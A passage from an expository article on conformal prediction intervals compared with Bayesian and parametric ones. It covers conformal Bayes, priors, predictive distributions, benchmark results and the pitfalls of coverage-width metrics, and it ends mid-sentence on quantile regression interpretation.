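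Guo and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with one input and 5,000 cases, half of them for calibration. All the methods used the same type of neural network and had marginal coverage of 90% to 91%. The average widths depended strongly on the skewness of the outcomes, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution:

| Method | Width, skewness 0.66 | Width, skewness 2.70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
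| CQR | 5.95 | 5.35 |
| CIR | 5.90 | 3.78 |
| CIR+ | 5.72 | 3.64 |
| Histogram method | 5.63 | 3.39 |

At the higher skewness, CIR+ intervals were 32% narrower than CQR intervals. Coverage in the worst-covered slice of cases was 88.9% for CIR+ and 87.5% for CQR, so the narrower intervals did not result from lower coverage in that slice. The histogram method produced even narrower intervals but took about 120 times as long to run as CIR+. At the lower skewness, CIR+ intervals were only 4% narrower than CQR intervals, because an interval with equal tails is already close to the shortest one.

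## Can a parametric or Bayesian model be given a conformal guarantee?

Yes, because the rank argument works with any score, including one from a Gaussian process, a mean-variance network or a Bayesian posterior, even if the model is wrong. In *Conformal predictive distributions with kernels*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2017) distinguish the hard model, which validity depends on, from the soft model, which only helps make predictions precise. In conformal prediction, the hard model is that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. The soft model includes assumptions such as normal noise, a linear formula and a prior. The coverage of an ordinary Bayesian interval depends on all these assumptions.

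### Turning a model into a score

The simplest model-based score is the spread-scaled error described earlier, with the model's own predicted standard deviation as the divisor.

Another choice of score is the negative predictive density, −p(y | x, D), which gives unlikely outcomes high scores. The prediction set then contains every outcome whose density is above a calibrated threshold, and it can have two pieces if the distribution has two peaks. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that, under certain technical assumptions, these sets are Bayes-optimal among all sets with the same coverage.

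Even when the normal model is correct, the two scores give different intervals. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 5 and 15, the scaled error (the error divided by the standard deviation) gives ±8.2 and ±24.7, with 90% coverage in each half. The density score gives ±10.2 and ±21.1, which reduces the average half-width from 16.4 to 15.7, but coverage becomes 96% in the quiet half and 84% in the noisy half. Outcomes in the noisy half are more spread out, so their density is lower and a single density threshold excludes more of them. The density score is therefore the better choice only when a small average width matters more than even coverage.

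*Hedging predictions in machine learning* compares conformal ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal predictor on simulated data. The two appeared equally good when the model was correct, but when it was wrong, the conformal intervals became less precise while remaining valid. A wrong model can make Bayesian predictions misleading, whereas the worst it can do to conformal predictions is make them useless.

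### The cost when the model is right

Burnaev and Vovk (2014), in *Efficiency of conformalized ridge regression*, worked out how much conformalising changes a correct model's intervals. They assumed a linear relationship, a fixed number of inputs and normal noise with a known standard deviation σ. They then compared the Bayesian ridge regression interval with a full conformal version that calibrates each side separately. As the number of cases n grows, the difference between the two upper endpoints, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

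τ(1 − τ)/f(q)² − σ²m′Σ⁻¹m.

Here τ = 1 − α/2, q is the τ-quantile of the noise, and f(q) is the noise density at q. The vector m is the average of the inputs, and Σ is the matrix of their average products. The first term is the variance of an ordinary sample quantile. It appears because the conformal method estimates the tail from ranked errors, while the Bayesian formula takes the tail from the normal distribution. The second term is between 0 and σ², and equals σ² if the model has an intercept. The lower endpoints behave in the same way.

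With σ = 10, an intercept and 1,000 cases, the conformal and parametric endpoints typically differ by about 0.6 for a 90% interval, which is small compared with the half-width of 16.4, and by 1.5 for a 99% interval. With 100 cases, the typical difference at 90% is about 1.9, and a 99% conformal interval calibrated separately on each side would be infinite. A conformal endpoint can fall inside or outside the parametric one, so the conformal interval is not systematically wider in large samples.

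The result also holds for ordinary least squares. Under these assumptions, the conformal intervals also have approximately the right coverage at each x, because they are close to the correct intervals. Without the assumptions, only marginal coverage is guaranteed.

### Reusing posterior samples

The posterior of most Bayesian models has no closed form, so analysts draw thousands of parameter values from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits probable values more often. Full conformal prediction would need a new posterior for every candidate outcome. In one test in *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (Fong and Holmes, 2021), a single run took about 22 seconds. At that rate, a separate run for each combination of 100 candidate outcomes and 133 new cases would take more than three days.

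Fong and Holmes avoid these runs by reweighting the samples they already have. By Bayes' rule, adding a case with inputs x and outcome y multiplies the posterior by p(y | x, θ). Each sampled parameter value θₜ therefore gets a weight

wₜ = p(y | x, θₜ) / Σₛ p(y | x, θₛ),

and the updated predictive density for case i is

Σₜ wₜ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θₜ).

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and three posterior samples of the mean are 48, 50 and 52. With a candidate outcome of 70, the samples get weights of 0.21, 0.32 and 0.47, and their average moves from 50 to 50.5. The method computes the densities of all n + 1 cases with these weights, ranks them and keeps the candidate unless its density is among the lowest.

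The reweighting is usually stable because one more case changes the posterior only slightly, but it can fail if the new case has a very strong influence on the fit. The coverage guarantee is approximate in practice because it depends on the quality of the samples.

Fong and Holmes tested the method on 442 diabetes patients with an 80% target, averaging over 50 random splits. The model was a linear regression with normal noise. They used a reasonable prior for the noise and then a bad one that pulled its standard deviation towards zero. Widths are in standard deviations of the outcome:

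| Method | Coverage, reasonable prior | Width | Coverage, bad prior | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian interval | 80.6% | 1.84 | 56.3% | 1.14 |
| Conformal Bayes | 80.8% | 1.87 | 80.9% | 1.87 |

The bad prior did not widen the conformal intervals because it made the noise estimate too small for all patients alike, which hardly changes the ranking of the densities. A prior that distorted the predictions would have done more harm.

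A simulation with five groups of ten cases shows a less uniform error. The model assumed the same noise in every group, but the true standard deviations were very different. Fong and Holmes fitted one model to all the groups, so that they shared information, but ranked the densities within each group. The target was again 80%:

| True noise | Bayesian coverage | Bayesian width | Conformal coverage | Conformal width |
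| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.28 | 100% | 3.57 | 83.6% | 1.23 |
| 0.76 | 97.4% | 3.59 | 82.4% | 2.28 |
| 1.11 | 82.6% | 3.61 | 79.6% | 3.47 |
| 1.24 | 82.6% | 3.65 | 78.6% | 4.01 |
| 2.30 | 52.2% | 3.61 | 81.2% | 7.27 |

When the noise was the same in every group, the conformal intervals were 13% wider than the Bayesian ones, because each group had only ten cases to rank.

Lowering coverage to bring it closer to the target can make prediction sets less useful. On breast cancer data with two possible labels, the Bayesian sets covered 99.0% of outcomes at an 80% target and contained 1.06 labels on average. The conformal sets covered 81.2% and contained 0.81 labels on average, so at least 19% of them were empty. The Bayesian sets would be more useful to a doctor.

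### Priors that narrow the sets

A good prior can make conformal sets smaller without putting their coverage at risk. *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) describes a 2023 theorem by Peter Hoff. Under mild conditions, full conformal prediction with the posterior predictive density as its score minimises the expected size of the prediction set, averaged over the prior on the parameters, among all methods with equal or greater coverage. *Bayes with No Shame* describes the general approach as choosing a constraint, such as marginal coverage, and then minimising Bayesian risk among the methods that satisfy it.

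Deliu and Liseo illustrate the effect of the prior with 20 simulated counts, each the number of successes in 20 trials with a success probability of 0.7. Under strong priors that conflicted with the data, the Bayesian intervals had less than their target coverage of 90%. Conformal intervals had more than 90% coverage under every prior and were narrowest when the prior mean was near 0.7. The approach suits official statistics for small areas, where a district may have only a few respondents and a prior can draw on data from other districts.

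A strong but wrong prior can make the sets very wide. Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron (2026), in *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction*, limit this damage by putting the prior on the errors of an already trained model, which is easier than choosing one for thousands of network weights. Their prior assumes that the average error is near zero. In the simpler of their two versions, the score is the distance of an error from a·r̄, where r̄ is the average of the other errors and

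a = v²/(v² + s²/n), with v² = max(r̄² − s²/n, 0).

Here s² is the variance of those n errors. With ten errors and s = 5, s²/n is 2.5. An average error of 1 could easily be chance, so a is 0 and the score is the ordinary absolute error. An average of 2 gives a = 0.375 and shifts the centre by 0.75. An average of 10 gives a = 0.975, so the method corrects nearly all the bias. To keep the guarantee, the method recalculates these quantities for each candidate outcome, as in full conformal prediction. This takes little computation because the trained model stays fixed. The other version uses a heavy-tailed prior, whose influence fades when the data conflict with it.

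Ashouritaklimi and colleagues trained a model to estimate age from photographs of people aged 18 to 50. They then calibrated and tested it either on people in that age range or on people over 50. With only ten calibration cases and a 90% target, the average widths were:

| Score | Ages 18 to 50 | Over 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute error | 3.39 | 7.86 |
| Distance from the average error | 3.63 | 2.92 |
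| Fixed normal prior | 3.45 | 5.02 |
| Estimated shrinkage | 3.50 | 2.90 |
| Heavy-tailed prior | 3.44 | 2.86 |

Most of the gain for older people came from correcting the bias, which needs no prior. The prior helped mainly when there was no bias, by avoiding the harm from estimating one, and this benefit had practically disappeared with 50 calibration cases.

### Adding model uncertainty to the noise

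A score can also account for how well the training data determine the prediction at x. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CLAPS*, divide the error by √v(x), where

v(x) = h²(x) + φ(x)′Σφ(x).

The term h²(x) is the network's estimate of the noise variance. The other term measures uncertainty about the weights in the network's last layer, so a case unlike most of the training data gets a wider interval even if its estimated noise is low. The vector φ(x) contains the inputs to that layer, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's weights under a Laplace approximation. Noisy training cases have less influence on Σ.

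On eight real data sets with a 90% target, the intervals were on average only 1.3% narrower than those scaled by noise alone, with about the same coverage. In the 20% of cases least like the training data, the average width was almost unchanged and coverage rose by about half a percentage point. Calibration corrects for any model uncertainty that all cases share, so the extra term helps only where this uncertainty varies between cases. Kim and colleagues point out that the network may map an unfamiliar input to a familiar φ(x), which would make the extra term too small.

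### Conformal prediction as Bayesian quadrature

Quadrature means calculating an integral from a function's values at some points. Bayesian quadrature treats the function as uncertain and derives a probability distribution for the integral. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) applies this idea to the expected loss of a prediction set, such as its miss rate.

The n calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. For independent cases and continuous scores, the shares of future scores that fall in these gaps have a known joint distribution, whatever distribution the scores come from. It is the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, under which each share averages 1/(n + 1). If the threshold is the k-th smallest score, the miss rate is the total of the n + 1 − k gaps above it, which averages

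(n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).

The smallest k that brings this average to α or below is ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, the split conformal threshold. Split conformal prediction therefore controls the mean of the distribution. Snell and Griffiths instead require the loss to be below the target with high probability, such as 95%. For ordinary coverage, this requirement gives the same correction as Vovk's earlier result for a single calibration set.

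The method also applies to losses other than a simple miss. Snell and Griffiths tested it on photographs of everyday objects, where the loss was the share of objects in a photo missing from its predicted label set. They compared it with conformal risk control, which extends split conformal prediction to such losses but controls only the average loss. With 1,000 calibration photos, the loss exceeded the target in 43.8% of random splits under conformal risk control and in 5.1% under their method. Their label sets were only slightly larger, averaging 3.04 labels instead of 2.93.

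In a simulation with ten calibration cases, their rule exceeded the target loss of 0.4 in 0.11% of trials, compared with 20.9% for conformal risk control. The rule was allowed to exceed the target in 5% of trials, and its average loss was 0.18, so it was far more cautious than necessary. It assumes the highest possible loss within each gap, which has the most effect when there are few calibration cases.

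Snell and Griffiths present their bound as valid for any prior, given the observed losses. This is questionable, because the gaps have a Dirichlet distribution before anyone sees the losses. Someone with strong prior knowledge who saw unusually low losses could reasonably conclude that the calibration set was lucky.

### A calibrated distribution instead of one interval

Conformal predictive distributions provide a probability for every threshold, as a parametric model does. Vovk and colleagues construct one from ridge regression, extended with kernels so that it can fit curves. For each of the n training cases, they find the value Cᵢ of the new outcome at which the new case's error, with its sign, would equal that of case i. Both errors come from a fit that includes the new case, and the method first rescales them to allow for each case's influence on the fit. Each Cᵢ is the solution of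 a linear equation, so no search over candidates is necessary. If i of these values lie below y, the estimated probability of an outcome up to y is

Q(y) = (i + u)/(n + 1),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

In the earlier example with outcomes 2, 4, 6 and 8 and no inputs, the Cᵢ are the outcomes themselves. Two of them are below 5, so Q(5) is between 0.4 and 0.6. The range is narrower with more cases. If 96 of 99 values lie below the height of a flood wall, the estimated chance that the next flood exceeds it is between 3% and 4%.

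For independent cases from any one distribution, Q evaluated at the true outcome is uniform between 0 and 1. Outcomes therefore fall below the 5% point of the predicted distribution 5% of the time, and the same holds at every other level. These rates are again averages over training sets and new cases. If the predicted distribution has the same shape and spread for every case, fewer than 5% of outcomes fall below its 5% point in low-noise cases, and more than 5% do in high-noise cases. Vovk and colleagues contrast this average calibration with that of a correct Bayesian model, whose predictive distribution is calibrated given the training data and the inputs of the new case.

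*Universally consistent predictive distributions (2017)* constructs conformal predictive distributions that approach the true conditional distributions as the data grow, but does not determine how fast they can converge.

### These data or repeated use

These methods stem from an old dispute about what the 90% in a 90% interval should refer to. Suppose an outcome is normal with a known standard deviation of 10. The prior for its mean is normal, centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and four observations average 70. The Bayesian 90% interval for the next outcome is 42.6 to 77.4. The standard frequentist interval, which ignores the prior, is 51.6 to 88.4.

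If the true mean is 70 and many people repeat the exercise, the Bayesian intervals cover 76% of new outcomes, while the frequentist ones cover 90%. If the true mean instead varies between repetitions exactly as the prior describes, both methods cover 90% overall. But among the repetitions where the four observations average 70, the Bayesian intervals still cover 90%, while the frequentist ones cover 78%.

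Snell and Griffiths quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who argued for the Bayesian side with the example of an astronaut about to leave for Mars. The astronaut wants to know the probability that this spacecraft will work, and would take little comfort from a statement about an "imaginary population" of similar craft. The objection partly applies to conformal prediction, whose guarantee averages over both calibration sets and new cases. A user with one calibration set and thousands of later predictions has many real new cases, but the other calibration sets are imaginary. Guarantees that hold for most calibration sets answer some of the objection, though they still do not describe the set actually drawn.

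Frequentists reply that a probability has little value if it depends on a wrong model. Deliu and Liseo cite critics who regard Bayesian intervals without frequentist coverage as a form of misrepresentation, and note that clinical trial regulators require explicit error control even for Bayesian designs. Fong and Holmes add that repeated use can test a frequentist statement, unlike a purely subjective one, which cannot be refuted.

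Fong and Holmes still find the Bayesian argument more persuasive when an expert has chosen the prior carefully and the model is right. When either is doubtful, they consider conformal intervals much more suitable. They recommend using both, because the two provide different information and a large gap between them suggests a problem with the model. In the diabetes test, comparing the Bayesian width of 1.14 with the conformal width of 1.87 would have revealed the bad prior.

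## Which methods give valid and narrow intervals in tests?

Among methods that reach the target coverage in tests, the one with the narrowest intervals varies by data set. Parametric intervals tend to be narrowest when their assumptions hold, and conformal calibration is the most dependable way to reach the target coverage.

### Simulations with a known truth

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, compared the classical linear-regression interval with conformal intervals built on the same least-squares fit. They simulated 50 data sets in each of three settings, with 100 cases, 10 inputs and a 90% target. In the first setting, the true relationship was linear and the noise normal. In the second, the relationship was curved, and the noise had such heavy tails that its variance was infinite. The third was linear again, but with correlated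 inputs and heavy-tailed noise whose spread varied with the inputs. The average widths were as follows, with coverage in brackets:

| Method | Linear, normal noise | Curved, heavy tails | Linear, uneven heavy tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parametric | 3.48 (90.0%) | 8.71 (93.3%) | 33.9 (94.3%) |
| Full conformal | 3.53 (90.4%) | 6.59 (91.5%) | 20.6 (90.4%) |
| Split conformal | 3.84 (90.5%) | 7.38 (89.8%) | 24.9 (89.6%) |
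| Jackknife | 3.40 (89.2%) | 6.27 (90.1%) | 19.2 (89.2%) |

The jackknife in the last row is a simpler version of the jackknife+. It centers its interval on the full model's prediction, sets the width from leave-one-out errors, and has no finite-sample coverage guarantee.

When the linear model was correct, full conformal intervals were only 1.5% wider than parametric ones. Split conformal intervals were 10% wider, largely because their model was trained on only 50 cases. Someone who knew the true line would have needed a width of 3.29.

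The parametric intervals covered too many outcomes when the errors had heavy tails, because a few enormous errors, once squared, greatly raise the estimated standard deviation. A conformal threshold depends only on how many errors exceed it. In the second setting, the standard errors of the widths were 0.77 for the parametric intervals and 0.53 for the split conformal intervals, so the difference in width could be due to chance.

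Lei and colleagues then simulated 500 cases with 490 inputs. With a linear relationship and normal noise, the parametric intervals had an average width of 24.2, compared with 8.05 for full conformal prediction. Split conformal prediction was impossible because 250 training cases cannot determine 490 coefficients.

This test was unfair to parametric methods because it used least squares without a penalty on the coefficients, which few statisticians would do here. Least squares had only about ten degrees of freedom left for estimating the noise, and its prediction errors were typically about seven times as large as the noise. The parametric interval was wide because the predictions were poor. Its coverage of 86.7%, with a standard error of 1.8 points, is compatible with the theoretical 90%.

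The full conformal result is also puzzling because it came from the same regression, and an interval of width 8 centred on such an inaccurate prediction would contain the outcome less than half the time. Lei and colleagues tested only a finite grid of candidate outcomes, which may have cut off the ends of much wider intervals.

When the test was repeated with ridge regression, the conformal intervals shrank to a width of about 3.4, close to the ideal, but the parametric ones still averaged 23.8 and covered practically every outcome. Both methods made the same predictions, with a mean squared error of 1.009. A normal interval based on that error would have been about 3.3 wide, so the baseline formula overestimated the spread about sevenfold. This shows that the formula was a bad choice, but not how a sensible parametric interval would have compared. The test does support split over full conformal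 prediction, because the full method took about a thousand times as long and gave almost the same width.

### The width to expect from a good model

Lei and colleagues also worked out when conformal intervals approach the best possible width. They assumed that the noise has the same distribution at every x, and that its density is symmetric around zero and never increases with distance from zero. The ideal interval is then μ(x) ± q, where μ(x) is the true mean and q is the 1 − α quantile of the absolute noise. No interval with conditional coverage is narrower, and none with marginal coverage has a smaller average width.

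A real model estimates μ(x) with some error. The best constant half-width around its predictions differs from q by at most

(M/2r) · E[(μ̂(X) − μ(X))²],

where M limits how steeply the density of the absolute noise can change and r is the lowest value of that density near q. The model's error is squared, so small errors cost little. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval is only 0.5% wider than the ideal. With model errors of 0.5, it is 12% wider.

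In split conformal prediction, calibration adds an error of order 1/√n, plus a term for how much the fitted model varies between training samples. The interval's width approaches the best possible width around the model's predictions as long as the model converges to some function as the data grow. If that function is the true mean (the model is consistent), the whole interval approaches the ideal one, and its conditional coverage approaches that of the ideal interval. For full conformal prediction, these results also require that changing one outcome barely changes the fit.

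The lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, can predict accurately even with many inputs. If only s of d inputs matter, its prediction error with n observations is of order s√(log d/n) under suitable conditions, so going from 100 to 10,000 inputs raises this term by only 41%. In simulations with the lasso, random forests and three other base models, coverage was almost exactly 90% for all five, and the interval widths closely followed the models' errors on new cases.

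Combining several splits to reduce the randomness of a single one can widen the intervals. Lei and colleagues considered running split conformal prediction N times, each with miscoverage α/N, and keeping only the overlap of the intervals. They proved that with a sufficiently stable model this eventually gives wider intervals than one split. With two splits and a 90% target, for example, each interval needs 95% coverage. If the two nearly coincide, their overlap is almost a 95% interval, which is about 19% wider than a 90% interval when the noise is normal.

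None of this theory covers noise that varies with x.

### Ten real data sets, with and without calibration

Dewolf and colleagues compared Bayesian, ensemble, quantile and conformal methods on ten data sets with 135 to 52,397 cases. They made 50 random splits of each and kept 20% of the cases for testing. Uncalibrated models trained on all the remaining cases, while conformalised ones trained on half and used the other half for calibration. The target was 90%, and the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. On the strength of concrete and on crime rates, coverage was as follows, with the average width in brackets:

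| Model | Concrete | Concrete, conformalised | Crime | Crime, conformalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process | 88.7% (1.01) | 90.0% (1.23) | 89.4% (1.97) | 90.0% (2.25) |
| Deep ensemble | 92.8% (1.19) | 89.3% (1.32) | 94.0% (1.85) | 90.8% (1.65) |
| Mean-variance network with dropout | 94.2% (1.21) | 90.1% (1.28) | 92.5% (1.68) | 90.9% (1.60) |
| Quantile regression | 91.4% (1.21) | 89.9% (1.32) | 85.7% (1.57) | 90.4% (1.70) |
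| Monte Carlo dropout | 58.0% (0.53) | 89.7% (1.35) | 54.6% (0.66) | 90.4% (1.81) |

Without calibration, Monte Carlo dropout did worst. On a data set of school test results, its intervals covered only 30.9% of outcomes. The version tested measured disagreement between runs of the network but left out the noise in the data.

Calibration brought average coverage to between 89% and 91.3% for every combination of model and data set except a Gaussian process on the naval propulsion data, where coverage was 85.9%. Chance is unlikely to explain this shortfall because there were thousands of calibration cases, so a numerical problem seems more probable.

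However, calibration did not always improve the intervals. On the concrete data, the deep ensemble, the mean-variance network and quantile regression all had higher coverage and narrower intervals without it, because they trained on twice as many cases. On the crime data, the deep ensemble and the mean-variance network covered too many outcomes without calibration, and calibration narrowed their intervals despite the smaller training set.

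No family of methods was consistently best. Among methods with an average coverage of at least 89%, conformalised random forests had the narrowest intervals on four data sets, conformalised quantile regression on two and a conformalised mean-variance network on one. An uncalibrated Gaussian process had the narrowest intervals on two of the other three data sets, and uncalibrated quantile regression did on the third.

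Models that assume normal noise did badly on two very skewed data sets of comments on Facebook and blog posts. On the Facebook data, intervals from an approximate Gaussian process covered 97.9% of outcomes, but their average width was 2.57, compared with 0.29 for conformalised quantile regression. A single interval containing the middle 90% of all outcomes, ignoring the inputs, would be only 0.86 wide, about a third of the Gaussian process's average. Conformal calibration cut the Gaussian process's average width to 0.79. Dewolf and colleagues left out the widths for deep ensembles and mean-variance networks on these data because they were so large.

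On the school test results, the narrowest valid intervals averaged 2.93, only about 10% narrower than the 3.24 spanned by the middle 90% of outcomes.

Dewolf and colleagues also varied the share of data set aside for calibration. Training on 75% of the available cases instead of 50% made the intervals 7% narrower on average, with no significant change in coverage. When they used all the cases for both training and calibration, coverage fell sharply for some models.

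Both studies are useful mainly as history. The methods could well rank differently today, because both studies predate many of the conformal scores now in use and the second used networks with a single hidden layer of 64 units.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Many recent tests compare conformal methods only with one another. *pyconformal* (2026) simulated a skewed outcome with 20,000 calibration cases. Thresholded intervals had the smallest average width (4.95), followed by CIR+ (5.02), CIR (5.18) and CQR (5.59), with coverage between 89.9% and 90.9%. This order matches earlier results, but the gap was smaller. Thresholded intervals were only 11% narrower than CQR's, compared with more than 50% narrower on the bicycle data described earlier. On real data, Guo and colleagues found that sometimes CIR+ and sometimes the histogram method had the narrowest intervals.

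Ordinary split conformal prediction can give more reliable intervals than CQR. It did so in one case in *PRecover 1.0* (2026), which uses neural networks to estimate process rates. The likely reason is that the network had estimated the quantiles poorly.

The advantage of full over split conformal prediction also shrinks quickly as the sample grows. *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes* (2025) compares the two on simulated outcomes that, like proportions, must fall within a fixed range. In one low-noise setting with 50 cases, split intervals were 13% wider on average than full ones (0.384 versus 0.341). With 1,000 cases, the average widths were 0.323 for split and 0.322 for full.

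If software gets the rank slightly wrong, its intervals can lose the coverage guarantee. *pyconformal* includes a test of the forecasting library statsforecast on three real series. With ten past errors for calibration, the library's 90% intervals covered only about 80% of outcomes, because it used a value just above the second-largest error instead of the largest, which the rank rule requires.

Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found few direct comparisons of Bayesian and conformal methods on shared benchmarks. They cite a 2023 comparison on estimating the direction a signal comes from, in which conformal prediction consistently reached its target coverage and Monte Carlo dropout did not.

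Zhan and colleagues compared six methods on one simulated and four real data sets, using 50 random training samples of each size. With 500 training cases and a 90% target, average coverage was:

| Method | Simulated | Robot arm | Concrete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single mean-variance network | 4.4% | 20.2% | 10.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.2% | 85.4% | 58.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 56.2% | 69.1% | 38.9% |
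| Variational Bayesian network | 76.5% | 72.1% | 55.4% |
| Normal distribution over weights | 55.6% | 74.3% | 50.8% |
| Split conformal | 86.9% | 90.0% | 59.2% |

The deep ensembles had far worse coverage than in the benchmark by Dewolf and colleagues, where they covered 92.8% of outcomes on the concrete data. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, so coverage can differ widely between implementations of the same method.

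On the concrete data, the conformal method's average coverage fell from 93% with 30 training cases to 59% with 500. With 100 calibration cases and exchangeable data, it should have stayed near 90%. Zhan and colleagues tested every model on one fixed set of cases, which probably differed from the cases used for training. As the model learned the training cases better, its calibration errors shrank, but its test errors may not have, which would leave the intervals too narrow. A mistake in the calibration code could also be responsible, because the method returned finite 90% intervals with 30 training cases, when the six cases available for calibration were too few to produce them.

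### Rankings that reverse

Zhan and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how far such rankings can be trusted when data are scarce. They scored whole predicted distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, so lower is better. On building energy-efficiency data with 50 training cases, Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.139 and deep ensembles 0.164. With 200 cases the order reversed, with dropout at 0.095 and ensembles at 0.090. Deep ensembles won on the yacht data with both 50 and 100 cases, and on the concrete data 200 cases were not enough to separate the two methods.

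A method that is better on average may still not come out ahead in the next experiment. According to the statistical analysis of the simulated data with 50 cases, dropout almost certainly had the better average score. But it would score better in only about 72% of new experiments of the same size, and raising this to 80% took around 200 cases.

The ranking of methods also depends on the score. Zhan and colleagues ranked them by the continuous ranked probability score and by the interval score, then measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The median τ was about 0.58 with 30 training cases and 0.75 with 500. In some samples of 100 cases, τ was slightly negative.

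### How random empty sets shorten the average

A useless method can score well on coverage and width, even when the comparison is precise and repeatable. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, give the example of two doctors who predict recovery times. Sixty per cent of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. The first doctor tells everyone "within four years". The second says "within five years" to a random three quarters of patients and tells the rest that they will recover immediately. Both are right for 60% of patients, but the second doctor's intervals average 3.75 years, which is shorter than the first doctor's four.

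The same trick works with conformal prediction. With probability 1 − p, return an empty set or a single point. Otherwise, return an interval with coverage (1 − α)/p. Overall coverage is still 1 − α, and the average width falls if

p × (width at coverage (1 − α)/p) < width at coverage 1 − α.

For a 90% target and p = 0.96, the remaining intervals need 93.75% coverage. The trick reduces the average width if this higher coverage makes them less than 4.2% wider.

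The trick does not reduce the average width when a normal model is correct, because a 93.75% interval is 13% wider than a 90% one. It can do so when the model is biased. Suppose every prediction is too low by 10 on average and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A 90% conformal interval based on absolute errors then extends about 11.3 to each side, and a 93.75% interval extends only 11.5. The trick lowers the average width from 22.6 to 22.1.

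Min and colleagues tested the trick on ten real data sets, after adding a bias to the outcomes to imitate a badly specified model. The average interval width fell on nine of them, by up to 5%, and coverage stayed at about 90%. Because the bias was added, the test does not show how often the trick would work on ordinary models. Nobody would use it openly, but a complicated method with random components could gain some of its apparent advantage in a similar way, which is a reason for caution when a new method's intervals are only a few per cent narrower.

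### Measures that catch these faults

The trick worsens the interval score, described earlier as a training loss, because the score penalises distant misses as well as width. In the biased example, ordinary conformal intervals score 23.5 on average. The randomised ones do worse, at 30.7, because a single-point interval misses by about 10 and the score multiplies that distance by 20.

The interval score penalises methods designed to give the shortest interval, though, because its expected value is lowest for the true 5% and 95% quantiles. For the earlier exponential outcome that starts at 40, the shortest 90% interval runs from 40 to 63.0 and scores 43.0. The equal-tailed interval is longer, from 40.5 to 70.0, but has a better (lower) score of 39.7. A few extreme outcomes can also dominate the average score.

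Measuring coverage by group reveals a different problem, which is that intervals may cover easy cases too often and hard ones too rarely. If there are no natural groups, researchers can form them from the inputs. *Conformalized Percentile Interval* (2026) divides test cases into four equal groups along the direction in which the inputs vary most, and plots each group's coverage against its average interval width. On one data set about computers, all five conformal methods in the comparison covered too few outcomes in the same group. Such checks are imprecise when the groups are small.

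Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, estimate coverage at each x instead of within fixed groups. They record whether each interval contains its outcome on a separate set of cases, then train a classifier to predict this from the inputs. The classifier's output is the coverage estimate. Their index is the average distance between this estimate and the target, which they split into undercoverage and overcoverage. In the earlier example, constant-width intervals with a 90% target covered 98.2% of a quiet majority and 57.0% of a noisy fifth. The index computed from these true coverages would be 13.2 percentage points, half from undercoverage and half from overcoverage.

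In simulations, Zhou and colleagues ranked nine methods by both the estimated index and the true one, and the rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.80. Constant-width conformal intervals covered easy cases too often and failed on outlying ones, while CQR and spread-scaled intervals had more even coverage. The estimated index depends on the classifier, however. Logistic regression was too simple to detect some of the failures, and a classifier that overfits could make even coverage look uneven.

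Neither of these checks would catch the random trick, because it gives every group the same share of empty sets. Min and colleagues therefore propose measuring stability by the variance of an interval's width across repeated runs on the same case with the same calibration data. Ordinary split conformal prediction with a fixed model scores zero. The trick scores above zero, and so does a method that divides errors by an estimated spread, if each run retrains the model of the spread. On the blog data, the spread-based method's score averaged 1.41, though it varied greatly, compared with 1.23 for the trick.

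A method can easily be stable without being useful. A method that assigns empty sets by a fixed but arbitrary rule, such as the last digit of a patient's record number, would be perfectly stable, but the interval score would still penalise it.

*Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) uses two other checks to evaluate intervals for formulas that stand in for slow engineering simulations. It compares actual with target coverage at several levels, since a method that meets its target at 90% can still miss it at 99%. It also plots each interval's width against the distance to the nearest training case, to see whether the intervals widen where training data are sparse.

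## Are distribution-free intervals harder to interpret than parametric models?

Whether distribution-free intervals are harder to interpret depends on what someone wants to learn. They may want to know how each input affects the outcome, how likely an outcome is in a particular case, how much of the uncertainty more data could remove, or what to do next. A small parametric model helps with all of these if its assumptions hold. A linear quantile regression shows the effects of the inputs in more detail, but it has many more coefficients to interpret. A conformal threshold alone shows only how large the model's errors usually are.

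### How the inputs affect the outcome

In ordinary linear regression, each input has one coefficient, which is the change in the mean outcome when that input rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Linear quantile regression has a separate coefficient at every quantile level. Suppose that monthly rents in a city, in euros, depend on floor area in square metres like this:

- 10% quantile: 200 + 6 × area
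- mean: 250 + 10 × area
- 90% quantile: 300 + 14 × area

The 80% interval runs from 500 to 1,000 euros for a 50-square-metre flat and from 800 to 1,700 euros for a 100-square-metre flat. Larger flats have higher rents on average, and their rents also vary more. The mean coefficient of 10 shows only the higher average.

The coefficient of 6 compares the cheap end of the market for flats of one size with the cheap end for flats one square metre larger. It does not mean that the owner of a cheap flat could charge 6 euros more after adding a square metre, because a flat that is cheap for its size now might not be after the extension. Means are simpler in this respect because the average of the individual changes always equals the change in the average, which is not generally true of quantiles.

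A quantile regression is also harder to summarise. With five inputs and nine quantile levels there are 45 coefficients, apart from the intercepts. If the quantiles are linear at every level, the mean coefficient is the average of all of them,

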